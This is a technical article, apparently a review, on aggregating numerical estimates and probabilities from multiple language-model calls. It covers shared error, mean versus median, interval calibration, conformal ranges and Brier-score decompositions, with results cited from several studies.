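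Results were similar on 500 questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, with a median ρ of 0.887 and a median reduction in error of 1.0%. On 15 questions about how many objects fill a container, the medians were 0.763 and 2.1%. Averaging helped gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, much more on the container questions. Its ρ was only 0.19, so thirty calls were equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and averaging reduced the error by 21.7%.

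The container questions come from *Probing LLM World Models*, which compared the median of 30 answers with one answer at temperature 0. For GPT-3.5, the median reduced the average error from 16.8 times the true value to 0.64 times. For GPT-4, it made almost no difference (1.04 and 1.00).

The September study covered 13 models with up to 20 billion parameters, also in teams of up to 30. Fortuna and Bertalanič based the main Fermi results on ten of them, because they had run the other three only with an older prompt. In these results, they counted errors above 3 orders of magnitude as 3. Shared error, including the overall bias, made up about 87% of the squared error, so adding calls could remove at most about 13%. Five calls reduced the mean absolute error from 1.84 to 1.73 orders of magnitude, or about 6%, and thirty reduced it to 1.71.

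In a team of thirty calls, at least one estimate came within a factor of ten of the truth on 57% of questions, compared with 32% for a single call. The team's geometric mean came that close on only 33%, because averaging can't pick out the best answer.

### Why the two gains differ

The two studies roughly agree on how much error is shared, but the gains from averaging, 1.7% and about 6%, are further apart. The studies differ in several ways:

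| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Models with main Fermi results | 10, with 3 to 15 billion parameters | 15, with 3 to 72 billion parameters |
| Prompt | Break the quantity into factors | Mixture of that prompt and a simpler one |
| Largest error counted | 3 orders of magnitude | 5 orders of magnitude |
| Single-agent baseline | Separate runs with one agent | Members of the same teams |
| Gain reported | Mean over models | Median over models |

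The cap on errors explains little of the gap between the September and November gains. With a cap of 5, the September gains would still be 5.5% for five agents and 6.4% for thirty. The prompt doesn't seem to be the main reason, because a second set of November data used the factor-based prompt throughout and again had a median gain of 1.7%. The choice of models or averages doesn't explain the gap either, because the mean November gain from thirty agents is about 2% for the ten models in both studies. The different baselines may contribute, but how much is unclear.

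Both studies probably overstate the shared error of a model that can reason before answering, because their prompts requested the final number before the reasoning. In the Australian example, four calls gave a wrong number and then wrote down working that contained a much better one. The tests also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, turned off optional thinking modes and gave the models no search tools. In November, gpt-oss-20b had the largest gain from averaging, 5.4%, and it reasons before answering regardless of the order the prompt requests.

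Mistakes in the answer key also look like shared error, because every draw is scored against the same wrong value. For example, realFP gives 2 × 10⁹⁰ as the number of a person's ancestors. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of the 529 questions because the models largely agreed with one another but were at least 1.5 orders of magnitude away from the key. They could independently check the reference value for only four of these, and the models were right on all four. Removing the 29 lowered the average size of the models' shared error by about 5%.

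In the September study, Fortuna and Bertalanič used a broader filter, repeating the analysis without 144 questions on which the models' median estimate was more than 3 orders of magnitude from the answer key. Shared error still made up 82% of the squared error. That figure may be too low, because a filter based on the models' answers also removes questions on which the key is right and the models share a large error.

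### Estimates drift toward a middle magnitude

Some of the shared error depends on the size of the quantity. In November, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. They fitted a line to each model's errors on realFP, excluding the most extreme questions. For every tenfold increase in the true value, the signed error fell by 0.21 to 0.48 orders of magnitude. The fitted lines crossed zero error at a median true value of about 2 million.

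Suppose a model has a slope of −0.36 and no error at 1 million. At a true value of 1 billion, which is three orders of magnitude higher, its typical error is 3 × −0.36 = −1.08 orders of magnitude, so it gives about 83 million. At a true value of 1,000, the error is +1.08 and it gives about 12,000. Averaging many calls would not correct either error.

Adding other models doesn't solve this, because they err in the same direction. On average, every model overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion. Any weighted average of their estimates is therefore biased in both ranges, since the weights are never negative. However, this trend explained a median of only 17% of the question-specific variance A.

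A correction fitted on labelled questions helped a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a straight line from the estimates to the true values on nine tenths of the questions and tested it on the rest. With thirty agents, the median reduction in error, compared with one uncorrected agent, was 4.3% with the correction and 1.5% without it. The correction removed the overall bias but left A almost unchanged. It uses only the estimate, so it adjusts an estimate of 1 million by the same amount whether the true value is near 1 million or is a larger number that the model underestimated.

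### Mixing models

Different models can cancel some of each other's question-specific errors. If M models all have variance A and their question-specific errors correlate at r, the variance of that part of their average is

A × (r + (1 − r)/M)

In November, r averaged 0.83 over all pairs of models, and was about 0.65 when Fortuna and Bertalanič limited the influence of extreme questions. By the formula, averaging five models leaves 0.86A in the first case and 0.72A in the second. Averaging doesn't shrink the overall bias in the same way when all the models are biased in the same direction. In the main November data, all 15 models had a positive mean error, so the bias of their average was the mean of their biases.

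Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and compared the mixture with teams that each consisted of five calls to one of the models. The mixture's error was 6.6% lower than the average error of those teams, but not significantly lower than that of the best model's team. They also tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. None was significantly better than a team of only gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model.

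A weaker model can cost more accuracy than its different errors bring. Suppose the standard deviation of its question-specific error is k times that of a better model. Ignoring bias and residuals, an equal-weight average of the two beats the better model only if

(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4 < 1

With r = 0.83, k has to be below 1.09, and with r = 0.65, below 1.20. So a model whose errors are typically 20% larger is already a doubtful addition. In November, the median model's mean absolute error was 34% higher than gpt-oss-20b's. Among mixtures of five models, the mixture's error correlated at 0.98 with its members' average error, but at only −0.10 with the similarity of their errors.

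The September study had a more favourable result. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined one answer from each of five models from different developers, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The combined answer had an error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, 25.8% below the average for the individual models. The best team made from only one of these models, five calls to OLMo-2-7B, had an error of 1.70.

However, in a separate run of the same five models, the combined estimate was within a factor of ten on only 33.1% of questions, compared with 38.4% in the first test and 34.5% for the OLMo team. This run used the median instead of the geometric mean, so the comparison isn't exact, but it makes the 25.8% gain seem less reliable.

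### Temperature and debate

Raising the temperature mostly adds error that averaging removes. In November, Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models. The typical spread within a team of ten grew from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the team's error hardly changed. A fell by about 4%, and B rose by a similar amount. In the September tests, the share of teams whose members all gave the same number fell from 33% to 4%, again with almost no effect on accuracy.

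Debate had the opposite effect on the spread, but improved accuracy just as little. In the November study, each agent had two chances to see its teammates' answers and revise its own. The average error was 2.281 orders of magnitude for one agent, 2.251 for five agents before debate, and 2.233 for five agents after it. Using five agents with debate therefore reduced the error by 2.1% compared with one agent, but required generating fifteen times as many answers. Debate improved the results of eight models and worsened those of four.

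Even the small gain may not come from exchanging answers. The error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude when agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, and by 0.021 when they saw their teammates' answers. Because of a software bug, some agents saw misread versions of their teammates' numbers, but excluding the affected teams hardly changed these results.

The Australian example shows how debate can make an average worse. The fourth call had the best estimate, 25 million metres. After receiving the other answers, most of which were near 4 million, it divided its own result by ten and answered 4 million too, although the prompt stated that consensus was not the goal.

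### Tests with commercial models

Averaging seems to help more with commercial models, but the tests are small. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested three small, inexpensive models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The test used 14 photographs of jars holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks.

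The mean squared error, in squared orders of magnitude, was 0.230 for one model's estimate and 0.195 for the average of three, one from each company. Averaging therefore reduced the error by 15%. Averaging the estimates of three independent, unbiased agents would have reduced it by 67%, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 such agents. The number that the three models settled on after a discussion had an error of 0.164.

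In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked three of the leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each of eight questions 30 times. Five were Fermi questions from the collection that includes realFP, and three asked for a company's 2024 figure, given its earlier data with the name removed. A fourth set of answers combined ten from each model. The table compares the average error of a single answer with the error of the plain mean of 30 answers, as percentages of the true value.

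| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 19 → 14 | 29 → 20 | 13 → 6 | 16 → 13 |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 135 → 126 | 421 → 403 | 42 → 41 | 110 → 72 |
| Restaurant spending and the US budget deficit | 17 → 13 | 23 → 6 | 30 → 30 | 23 → 6 |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 42 → 39 | 24 → 13 | 88 → 86 | 51 → 42 |
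| Units of blood donated per day | 20 → 9 | 17 → 1 | 65 → 55 | 35 → 16 |
| Share price, digital services | 18 → 15 | 23 → 18 | 14 → 14 | 13 → 11 |
| Share price, online retail | 18 → 16 | 26 → 26 | 23 → 23 | 17 → 15 |
| Streaming subscribers | 0.9 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.2 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.6 → 0.9 |

The median reduction over the eight questions was 18% for GPT-5, 37% for Gemini, 2% for Claude and 27% for the three together. The formula for the floor, applied to the reported errors and standard deviations, helps explain the differences. Shared error made up 18% to 59% of GPT-5's squared error, depending on the question. On the blood question, Gemini's estimates varied widely around the true value, so shared error was less than 1% of its squared error and averaging removed nearly all the error. On the online retailer's share price, all thirty of Claude's estimates were too low. Shared error was 98%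 of its squared error, and the mean was no closer to the true value than a typical answer.

These shares are not directly comparable with the 87% to 91% for small models, because Brenne and Meske's figures use the original units rather than orders of magnitude. The choice of questions may have favoured averaging, because Brenne and Meske dropped historical dates and celebrities' ages after finding that the models recalled or looked up the answers and so hardly varied. The eight remaining questions are too few to show how large the gain would be on other topics.

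The mean of all three models had the lowest error on three of the eight questions: restaurant spending and the two share prices. Part of its lead on the share prices came from which answers were in the mixed set. For the digital services company, those answers had an average individual error of 13.3%, compared with 13.9% in the best single-model set. On the other five questions, the lowest error came from thirty calls to Claude alone or Gemini alone, depending on the question.

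## Choosing mean or median and giving an error range

Suppose five agents estimate a quantity at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000. The arithmetic mean is 276, the geometric mean is about 151 and the median is 100. A trimmed mean drops the same number of estimates from each end and averages the rest. Dropping 80 and 1,000 gives a trimmed mean of 100.

The mean and the median each give the number closest to the estimates, but under different measures of distance, or loss. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, and the median minimizes the sum of absolute distances (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, *Wisdom of the Machines*, 2026).

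| Rule | What it minimizes | Result | Result if 1,000 becomes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Squared distances | 276 | 2,076 |
| Geometric mean | Squared distances between logarithms | 151 | 240 |
| Median | Absolute distances | 100 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | Squared distances to the remaining estimates | 100 | 100 |

One outlier can move the arithmetic mean any distance. The median stays within the range of the other estimates as long as fewer than half are outliers. The trimmed mean is reliable only if it drops every outlier. If two of the five agents had answered 1,000, dropping one estimate at each end would still leave one 1,000 in the average. The geometric mean dampens large outliers, but a single zero makes it zero, and it doesn't work for negative numbers.

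### When the mean is still right

An outlier can be correct. If the true value is equally likely to be any of the five estimates, answering 276 gives an expected squared error of about 131,000, compared with 162,000 for answering 100. The expected absolute errors are 290 and 188, so 100 is the better answer by that measure. If the penalty for an error grows with its square, the best answer is the mean of the probability distribution for the true value. Song, Wang and Kong (2026) also point this out in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*. However, the mean of the agents' estimates is a good substitute only if their spread resembles that distribution, which it doesn't if the 1,000 comes from a misplaced decimal point.

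The mean is also the right choice when estimates have to add up. Suppose three agents estimate the costs of a project's two parts at 10 and 40, 20 and 10, and 60 and 20. Their totals are 50, 30 and 80. The median costs are 20 and 20, which add up to 40, but the median total is 50. The mean costs are 30 and 23.3, which add up to the mean total, 53.3.

### Tests of the median against the mean

Talebirad and colleagues compared the mean and median on three sets of 100 images. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision estimated a person's weight, a small object's weight or an Amazon product's price. For the two weight tasks, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures, giving 225 answers per image. The researchers ranked the combined estimate's error among the errors of the individual answers. The median ranked better than the mean in every comparison they could test (p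 < 0.001). Ranks show how often a rule does well, not by how much, so this doesn't settle which rule has the lower squared error.

The median of the three models' answers at temperature 0 was closer to the truth than 68% of individual answers. This is partly because the middle of three answers can never be the furthest from the truth. Including answers at higher temperatures made no significant difference. Single models sometimes had a lower error than the three together, but none was best on every task. For prices, adding the product's title to the prompt reduced the median's average error from 88% to 45% of the true price.

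*Probing LLM World Models* also compared the median of 30 answers with their mean and the most frequent answer. Besides the container questions, it had 15 questions that asked for a 2024 figure, such as car sales, and supplied the previous figure. Another 51 asked for Kamala Harris's share of the vote, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true value for two of the ten models and a group of university students.

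| Answers | Median | Mean | Most frequent | One answer, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, containers | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, containers | 0.49 | 3.12 | 1.07 | 6.55 |
| Students, containers | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.61 | – |
| GPT-4, 2024 figures | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 figures | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, vote shares | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
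| Llama 3.1 70B, vote shares | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On the container questions, the error in GPT-3.5's mean averaged 1,588 times the true value. Asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers, from 0 to 73,384. No answer was more common than any other, but the median was 81 and the true number was 62.

The mean did as well as the median on vote shares. It was more accurate for three models, less accurate for two and equally accurate to two decimal places for the other five. Vote shares lie between 0 and 100%, and the prompt listed each state's past results, so large outliers were probably rare.

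Some outliers are refusals and should be left out of the average. Mistral 7B gave Tesla's revenue as 0 in nine of 30 answers, at least once with the explanation that the question was too speculative to answer. The record sheet should list a reply like that as missing.

Brenne and Meske scored only the mean on their eight questions, but they also published the medians. The next table compares the two for the set of 30 answers that mixed GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. It leaves out the question about streaming subscribers because its published medians are rounded too coarsely to compare.

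| Question | Error of the mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 13% | 15% |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 72% | 11% |
| Restaurant spending and the US budget deficit | 6% | 0.1% |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 42% | 17% |
| Units of blood donated per day | 16% | 2% |
| Share price, digital services | 11% | 12% |
| Share price, online retail | 15% | 20% |

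Including the three single-model sets, the mean was closer in 15 of 28 cases and the median in 13. But the mean's largest advantage was 30 percentage points, while the median's was 270, for Gemini's estimates of the subway's cost. The median is therefore the safer default for open-ended quantities. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), a study of forecasting with groups of language models, uses the median for numerical answers for the same reason. None of these comparisons included a geometric or trimmed mean, so they don't show whether the median would do better than those.

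### Why agreement is not accuracy

An averaged estimate is more useful with a range that probably contains the true value. This range usually comes from the standard error, the standard deviation of the N estimates divided by √N. But the standard error measures only how much the mean would change if the same agents answered again. It omits any error that all the answers share, because a shared error doesn't increase their spread.

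Take the error decomposition from the previous section, with a question-specific variance A of 0.9, a residual variance B of 0.1, no overall bias and 30 agents:

standard error = √(B/N) = √(0.1/30) ≈ 0.06

typical error = √(A + B/N) = √(0.9 + 0.1/30) ≈ 0.95

If these figures are in orders of magnitude, then judging by the standard error, the answer would seem accurate to within about 14%, but it is typically off by a factor of nine. A range of two standard errors on either side of the answer should contain the true value 95% of the time, but here it would do so about 10% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. Using 3,000 agents would shrink the standard error to 0.006 but leave the typical error at 0.95.

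Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of the online retailer's share price show the same problem. The thirty answers had a mean of $143 and a standard deviation of $6.61. The usual 95% range for the mean, about $141 to $145, did not include the true price of $184.63.

### Averaging the ends of stated ranges

Agents can also state a range themselves, giving a lower and an upper value that should contain the truth with a set probability, such as 90%. The simplest way to combine these intervals is to average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. For example, 80–120, 90–150 and 130–210 combine to give 100–160. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to average the logarithms of the ends. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the ends in this way across three wordings of each prompt.

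Averaging the ends of the agents' intervals gives an interval of their average width, however much the agents disagree. *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* notes that this can be too narrow when the intervals don't overlap. For example, 10–20 and 80–90 average to 45–55, a range that both agents consider unlikely. Averaging the agents' whole probability distributions would instead put about half the probability in each of the two original ranges. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that both methods give the same mean, but averaging the ends always gives less variance. The lower variance helps if the agents' intervals are too wide and hurts if they are too narrow.

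The midpoint of an averaged interval isn't necessarily a good point estimate. Song and colleagues looked for the rule that minimizes the worst-case squared error when the quantity has known limits and each extra agent adds no more information than the one before. Their rule moves the average midpoint toward the middle of the possible range. For example, if five agents give 40% intervals on a scale from 0 to 100, an average midpoint of 70 becomes 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. With 90% intervals, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50, whatever the agents report. A typical group could do much better than the worst case, but these results are a reason to ask agents for a best estimate as well as an interval.

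### Testing coverage

Coverage is the share of questions on which the true value falls inside the interval. For 90% intervals, it should be close to 90%. On 100 questions, the observed share has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a result of 86% could easily be chance, but 70% would be clear evidence of overconfidence.

Coverage alone rewards intervals that are uselessly wide. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, adds a penalty for width:

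interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the true value

Here α is 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 170, the interval 100–160 scores 60 + 20 × 10 = 260, and 80–180 scores 100. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) applies the score to logarithms so that questions with large answers don't dominate the average.

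Language models' intervals are usually too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasts and let them search a collection of news articles. The share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4, it was 75% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68% when the prompt didn't specify a probability. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested 11 models on statistics about health, personality and jobs, and found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

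Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not make its interval more likely to contain the true answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked GPT-4o-mini Fermi questions and found that its 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained the true answer 63%, 59% and 64% of the time.

Averaging the endpoints of the intervals doesn't reliably correct this. In Brenne and Meske's experiment, 90% intervals from single answers contained the true value 74% of the time for GPT-5, 54% for Gemini and 66% for Claude. The averaged intervals contained it on six, five and six of the eight questions, respectively. The averaged intervals for the mixed set contained it on all eight, but a method with a true coverage of 75% would also achieve this one time in ten.

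Studies of human judgment had larger samples. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, analysed 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that the averaged values were well calibrated.

Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, compared several other rules for combining intervals. In one dataset, bank traders and finance students gave 90% intervals that contained the correct answer only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Taking the mean or median of the lower ends and of the upper ends still left coverage far below 90%. Using the lowest lower end and the highest upper end brought coverage close to 100% in large groups, but made the intervals too wide to be informative.

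A compromise worked better, using the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends. In a second data set, with 80% intervals, groups of eight reached 81.5% coverage this way, while averaging never exceeded 65%. In a third, where individuals' 90% intervals already had 82% coverage, the compromise made the intervals too wide, and the medians of the ends worked best. *Combining Interval Forecasts* likewise concludes that the best rule depends on how overconfident the members are and how much their errors have in common.

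Language models tend to be very overconfident, so the quartile rule looks like the better starting point for them. But it widens the interval only if the agents' endpoints differ, and repeated calls to one model may give nearly identical intervals.

Epstein and colleagues propose a more extreme version for repeated calls. They hypothesize that each answer reflects only a random part of the distribution the model could infer from what it has learned. If so, the right 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile of the lower ends from many calls to the 95th percentile of the upper ends. That interval would still reflect the model's own uncertainty, which can be wrong.

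### Building a range from past errors

A more dependable method takes the width of the range from the group's errors on labelled questions. These errors include the shared part, because they measure the distance to the truth and not to the other agents. Statisticians call the method split conformal prediction. For a 90% range, it works like this:

1. Put n labelled questions to the group and combine the answers with the same rule that will produce the final estimate.
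2. Calculate the absolute error of each combined estimate. For Fermi questions, use orders of magnitude.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Calculate 0.9 × (n + 1), round it up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest error as q.
5. For a new question, the range is the combined estimate plus or minus q.

With 49 labelled questions, k is 45. Suppose the 45th smallest error is 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. If the group estimates a new quantity at 4 million, the range is about 250,000 to 63 million. This wide range reflects the group's past accuracy. The method needs at least nine labelled questions for a 90% range, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At each of these minimums, q is the largest past error.

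The range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value if the labelled questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order from the same pool. This guarantee doesn't hold if the labelled questions are about geography and the new one is about medical costs, or if the labelled questions are easy and the new one is hard.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all questions, not to each type of question. Qin and Andriushchenko found that most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Correcting every range by the same amount could leave it too wide for small quantities and too narrow for large ones.

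Two variants use the intervals that agents state. Epstein and colleagues measure how far the true value falls outside each stated interval, counting the distance as negative if it falls inside, and move both ends outward by the k-th smallest of these distances. On 500 new questions, this brought the intervals of three inexpensive models close to the intended coverage and reduced the average score of their 99% intervals by 59%.

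Hobor and colleagues divide each error by the width of the stated interval, so q becomes a multiplier. If q is 1.5 and the agents' averaged interval is 60 wide, the range is the estimate plus or minus 90. They calculated q on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest, where coverage was close to 95% in most cases.

Scaling by width makes sense only if agents give wider intervals when they are less accurate. They did in Brenne and Meske's data, where the rank correlation between relative width and relative error was 0.57 for GPT-5, 0.51 for Claude and 0.28 for Gemini. Some of this correlation may only reflect differences between the eight questions, since harder ones can produce both wider intervals and larger errors.

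Epstein's and Hobor's teams both corrected single models, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how the estimate was made, so it also holds for a group. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) applies conformal methods to averages of statistical models and notes that most earlier research on model averaging dealt only with the point estimate. Changing the models, the prompt or the averaging rule changes the errors, so q must then be recalculated.

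## Averaging probabilities that a statement is true

Suppose three agents assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 to a claim that turns out to be true. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, which average 0.0842. The mean of the three probabilities is 0.75, which has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.0217, equals the variance of the probabilities around their mean, (0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.04)/3.

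### A guarantee against the average agent

The same equality holds for every claim and every group. Let p₁ to pₙ be the agents' probabilities, p̄ their mean, and Y the outcome, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each agent's error splits into the error of the mean and the agent's distance from the mean:

pᵢ − Y = (p̄ − Y) + (pᵢ − p̄)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the agents gives

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Y)² = (p̄ − Y)² + 2(p̄ − Y) × (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄) + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

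The middle term is zero, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. What remains can be rearranged to

(p̄ − Y)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Y)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Averaged over a set of claims, the left side is the Brier score of the mean probability. It equals the agents' average Brier score minus the average variance of their probabilities. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result for weighted averages. Machine-learning researchers call this result the ambiguity decomposition, and *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits it to a 1995 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby.

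The proof doesn't assume that the agents are independent, calibrated or competent. The variance also doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. If the claim in the example had been false, the agents' average squared error would have been 0.5842 and the squared error of their mean would have been 0.5625, again a difference of 0.0217. So calculating a group's gain over its average member doesn't require labelled questions, although calculating its score does.

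Averaging helps little when agents nearly agree. For a model whose repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.02, averaging many calls lowers the Brier score by about 0.0004. If the standard deviation is 0.13, the score falls by about 0.017.

The guarantee is only that the mean does at least as well as the average agent, so the best agent can still beat it. The agent that answered 0.95 had a squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.0625 for the mean. A single agent can also beat the mean over many claims. In the table of ten claims in the opening section, agents A, B and C have Brier scores of 0.150, 0.186 and 0.205, an average of 0.1805. Subtracting the average variance of 0.0155 gives the group's score of 0.165, which is better than B, C and the average of the three agents, but worse than A alone.

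For two agents, it is easy to work out when the mean beats both. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so the mean beats the better agent only if

average squared difference between their probabilities > 2 × difference between their Brier scores

If two agents score 0.15 and 0.17, averaging their probabilities beats the better agent only when the average squared difference between the probabilities exceeds 0.04, which means they typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the agents rarely disagree that much, the better agent alone will do better than the average, provided that labelled questions have shown which one that is. Without such questions, the realistic alternative to averaging is to pick an agent at random. The expected score is then the average of the agents' scores, and the averaged probability never scores worse than that.

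### What averaging does to calibration

Calibration has no similar guarantee. Suppose three agents judge a set of claims, 65% of which are true, and their probabilities average 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, which are too high by 20, 15 and 10 points. The group's probabilities average 0.80, which is 15 points too high. The overall gap between the group's average probability and the fraction of claims that are true always equals the average of the agents' gaps, because the group's average probability is the average of theirs.

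As with estimates of a quantity, averaging cancels gaps in opposite directions but not a gap that the agents share. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, call an overall gap of zero "global calibration" and treat it as the minimum requirement. This requirement is weak, because an agent that answers either 0.95 or 0.05, and is wrong one time in five in both cases, can meet it and still be badly overconfident.

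Disagreement has a separate effect. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates it with a coin example. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and the claim is that it is the two-headed one. Two agents each see a different flip of the drawn coin. An agent that sees heads should answer 2/3, because heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, and an agent that sees tails should answer 0. The table shows the expected results of 80 draws.

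| Flips | Draws | Two-headed coins | Observed frequency | Mean of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| One heads, one tails | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Both tails | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, since each sees heads in 60 of the 80 draws and the coin is two-headed in 40 of those. But their mean is underconfident. It is too low when both see heads and too high when they see different sides.

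This happens whenever calibrated agents differ. Write E[ ] for the average over all claims. If agent i is calibrated, a share p of the claims it puts at p are true, so E[Y·pᵢ] = E[pᵢ²]. Averaging this over the agents gives

E[Y·p̄] = (1/n) Σ E[pᵢ²] = E[p̄²] + E[V]

where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities on a claim. If the mean were calibrated, E[Y·p̄] would equal E[p̄²]. It is larger whenever the agents disagree on some claims. Since the overall gap is zero, a straight line that predicts the outcome from p̄ has a slope of 1 + E[V]/Var(p̄), where Var(p̄) is the variance of the mean across claims. A slope above 1 means that the observed frequencies differ more from claim to claim than the stated probabilities do, which is underconfidence. In the coin example, the slope is 1.5.

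Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless all the weight is on one forecast. Writers often cite Hora (2004), *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, for the same result, but it covers probability distributions for quantities, not true-or-false claims.

E[V] is also the amount by which averaging lowers the Brier score. For calibrated agents, the gain in accuracy therefore equals the underconfidence, so the mean can't improve on its average member and stay calibrated. Wu and Gales similarly concluded that if image classifiers and their average were all calibrated on the same groups of images, the average would be no more accurate than its typical member. In the coin example, a single agent has a Brier score of 0.167 and the mean has 0.139. Answering with the observed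 frequencies would score 0.100, so the mean achieves less than half of the possible improvement.

### When overconfident agents cancel out

Language models are more often overconfident than calibrated, so averaging can also help calibration. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived a formula for how much. They measure overconfidence as the actual Brier score minus the score that would be expected if the stated probabilities were right, which is the average of p(1 − p). The result is zero for a calibrated agent, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. With equal weights,

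overconfidence of the mean = agents' average overconfidence − 2 × average variance

The variance counts twice because averaging lowers the actual Brier score by that amount and raises the expected score by the same amount.

Suppose two agents judge 100 claims and always answer 0.9 or 0.1. Each assigns 0.9 to 50 claims, of which 41 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 9 are true. The observed frequencies are 0.82 and 0.18, so both agents are overconfident. The table shows how the mean of their answers depends on the number of claims on which they disagree. On those claims the mean is 0.5, and half of them are true.

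| Claims on which the agents disagree | Claims both put at 0.9 | Of these, true | Observed frequency | Mean of 0.9 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 41 | 0.82 | overconfident |
| 20 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | calibrated |
| 36 | 32 | 32 | 1.00 | underconfident |

The agents are equally accurate and equally overconfident in all three rows. With 20 disagreements, the overconfidence of 0.064 is exactly twice the average variance of 0.032, so the two effects cancel. In the top row, the agents make the same mistakes and averaging changes nothing.

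Linear pooling spreads out the combined forecast, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give this as part of the explanation for the linear pool's good record in practice. Jose, Grushka‐Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, based a rule for forecasts of quantities on the same point. They drop the outermost forecasts when the forecasters disagree a lot and their pool is underconfident, and drop the middle ones, which widens the pool, when the forecasters are overconfident and give similar forecasts.

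Experiments with image classifiers show both effects. When Rahaman and Thiery averaged 30 neural networks, the average was consistently less confident than the individual networks, which improved calibration only when those networks had been overconfident. Training networks on blends of two pictures tends to make them underconfident, and averaging networks trained this way made calibration worse in all four comparisons. In the largest change, the expected calibration error rose from 4.9% for single models to 9.1% for the average.

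Repeated calls to one language model usually give similar answers, so they fall near the top row of the table, and their average is likely to be about as overconfident as a single call. Different models disagree more, and their average could fall in any row. Comparing the agents' probabilities shows how much they disagree but not how overconfident they are, so checking whether the two effects cancel requires questions with known answers.

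### Averaging log-odds instead

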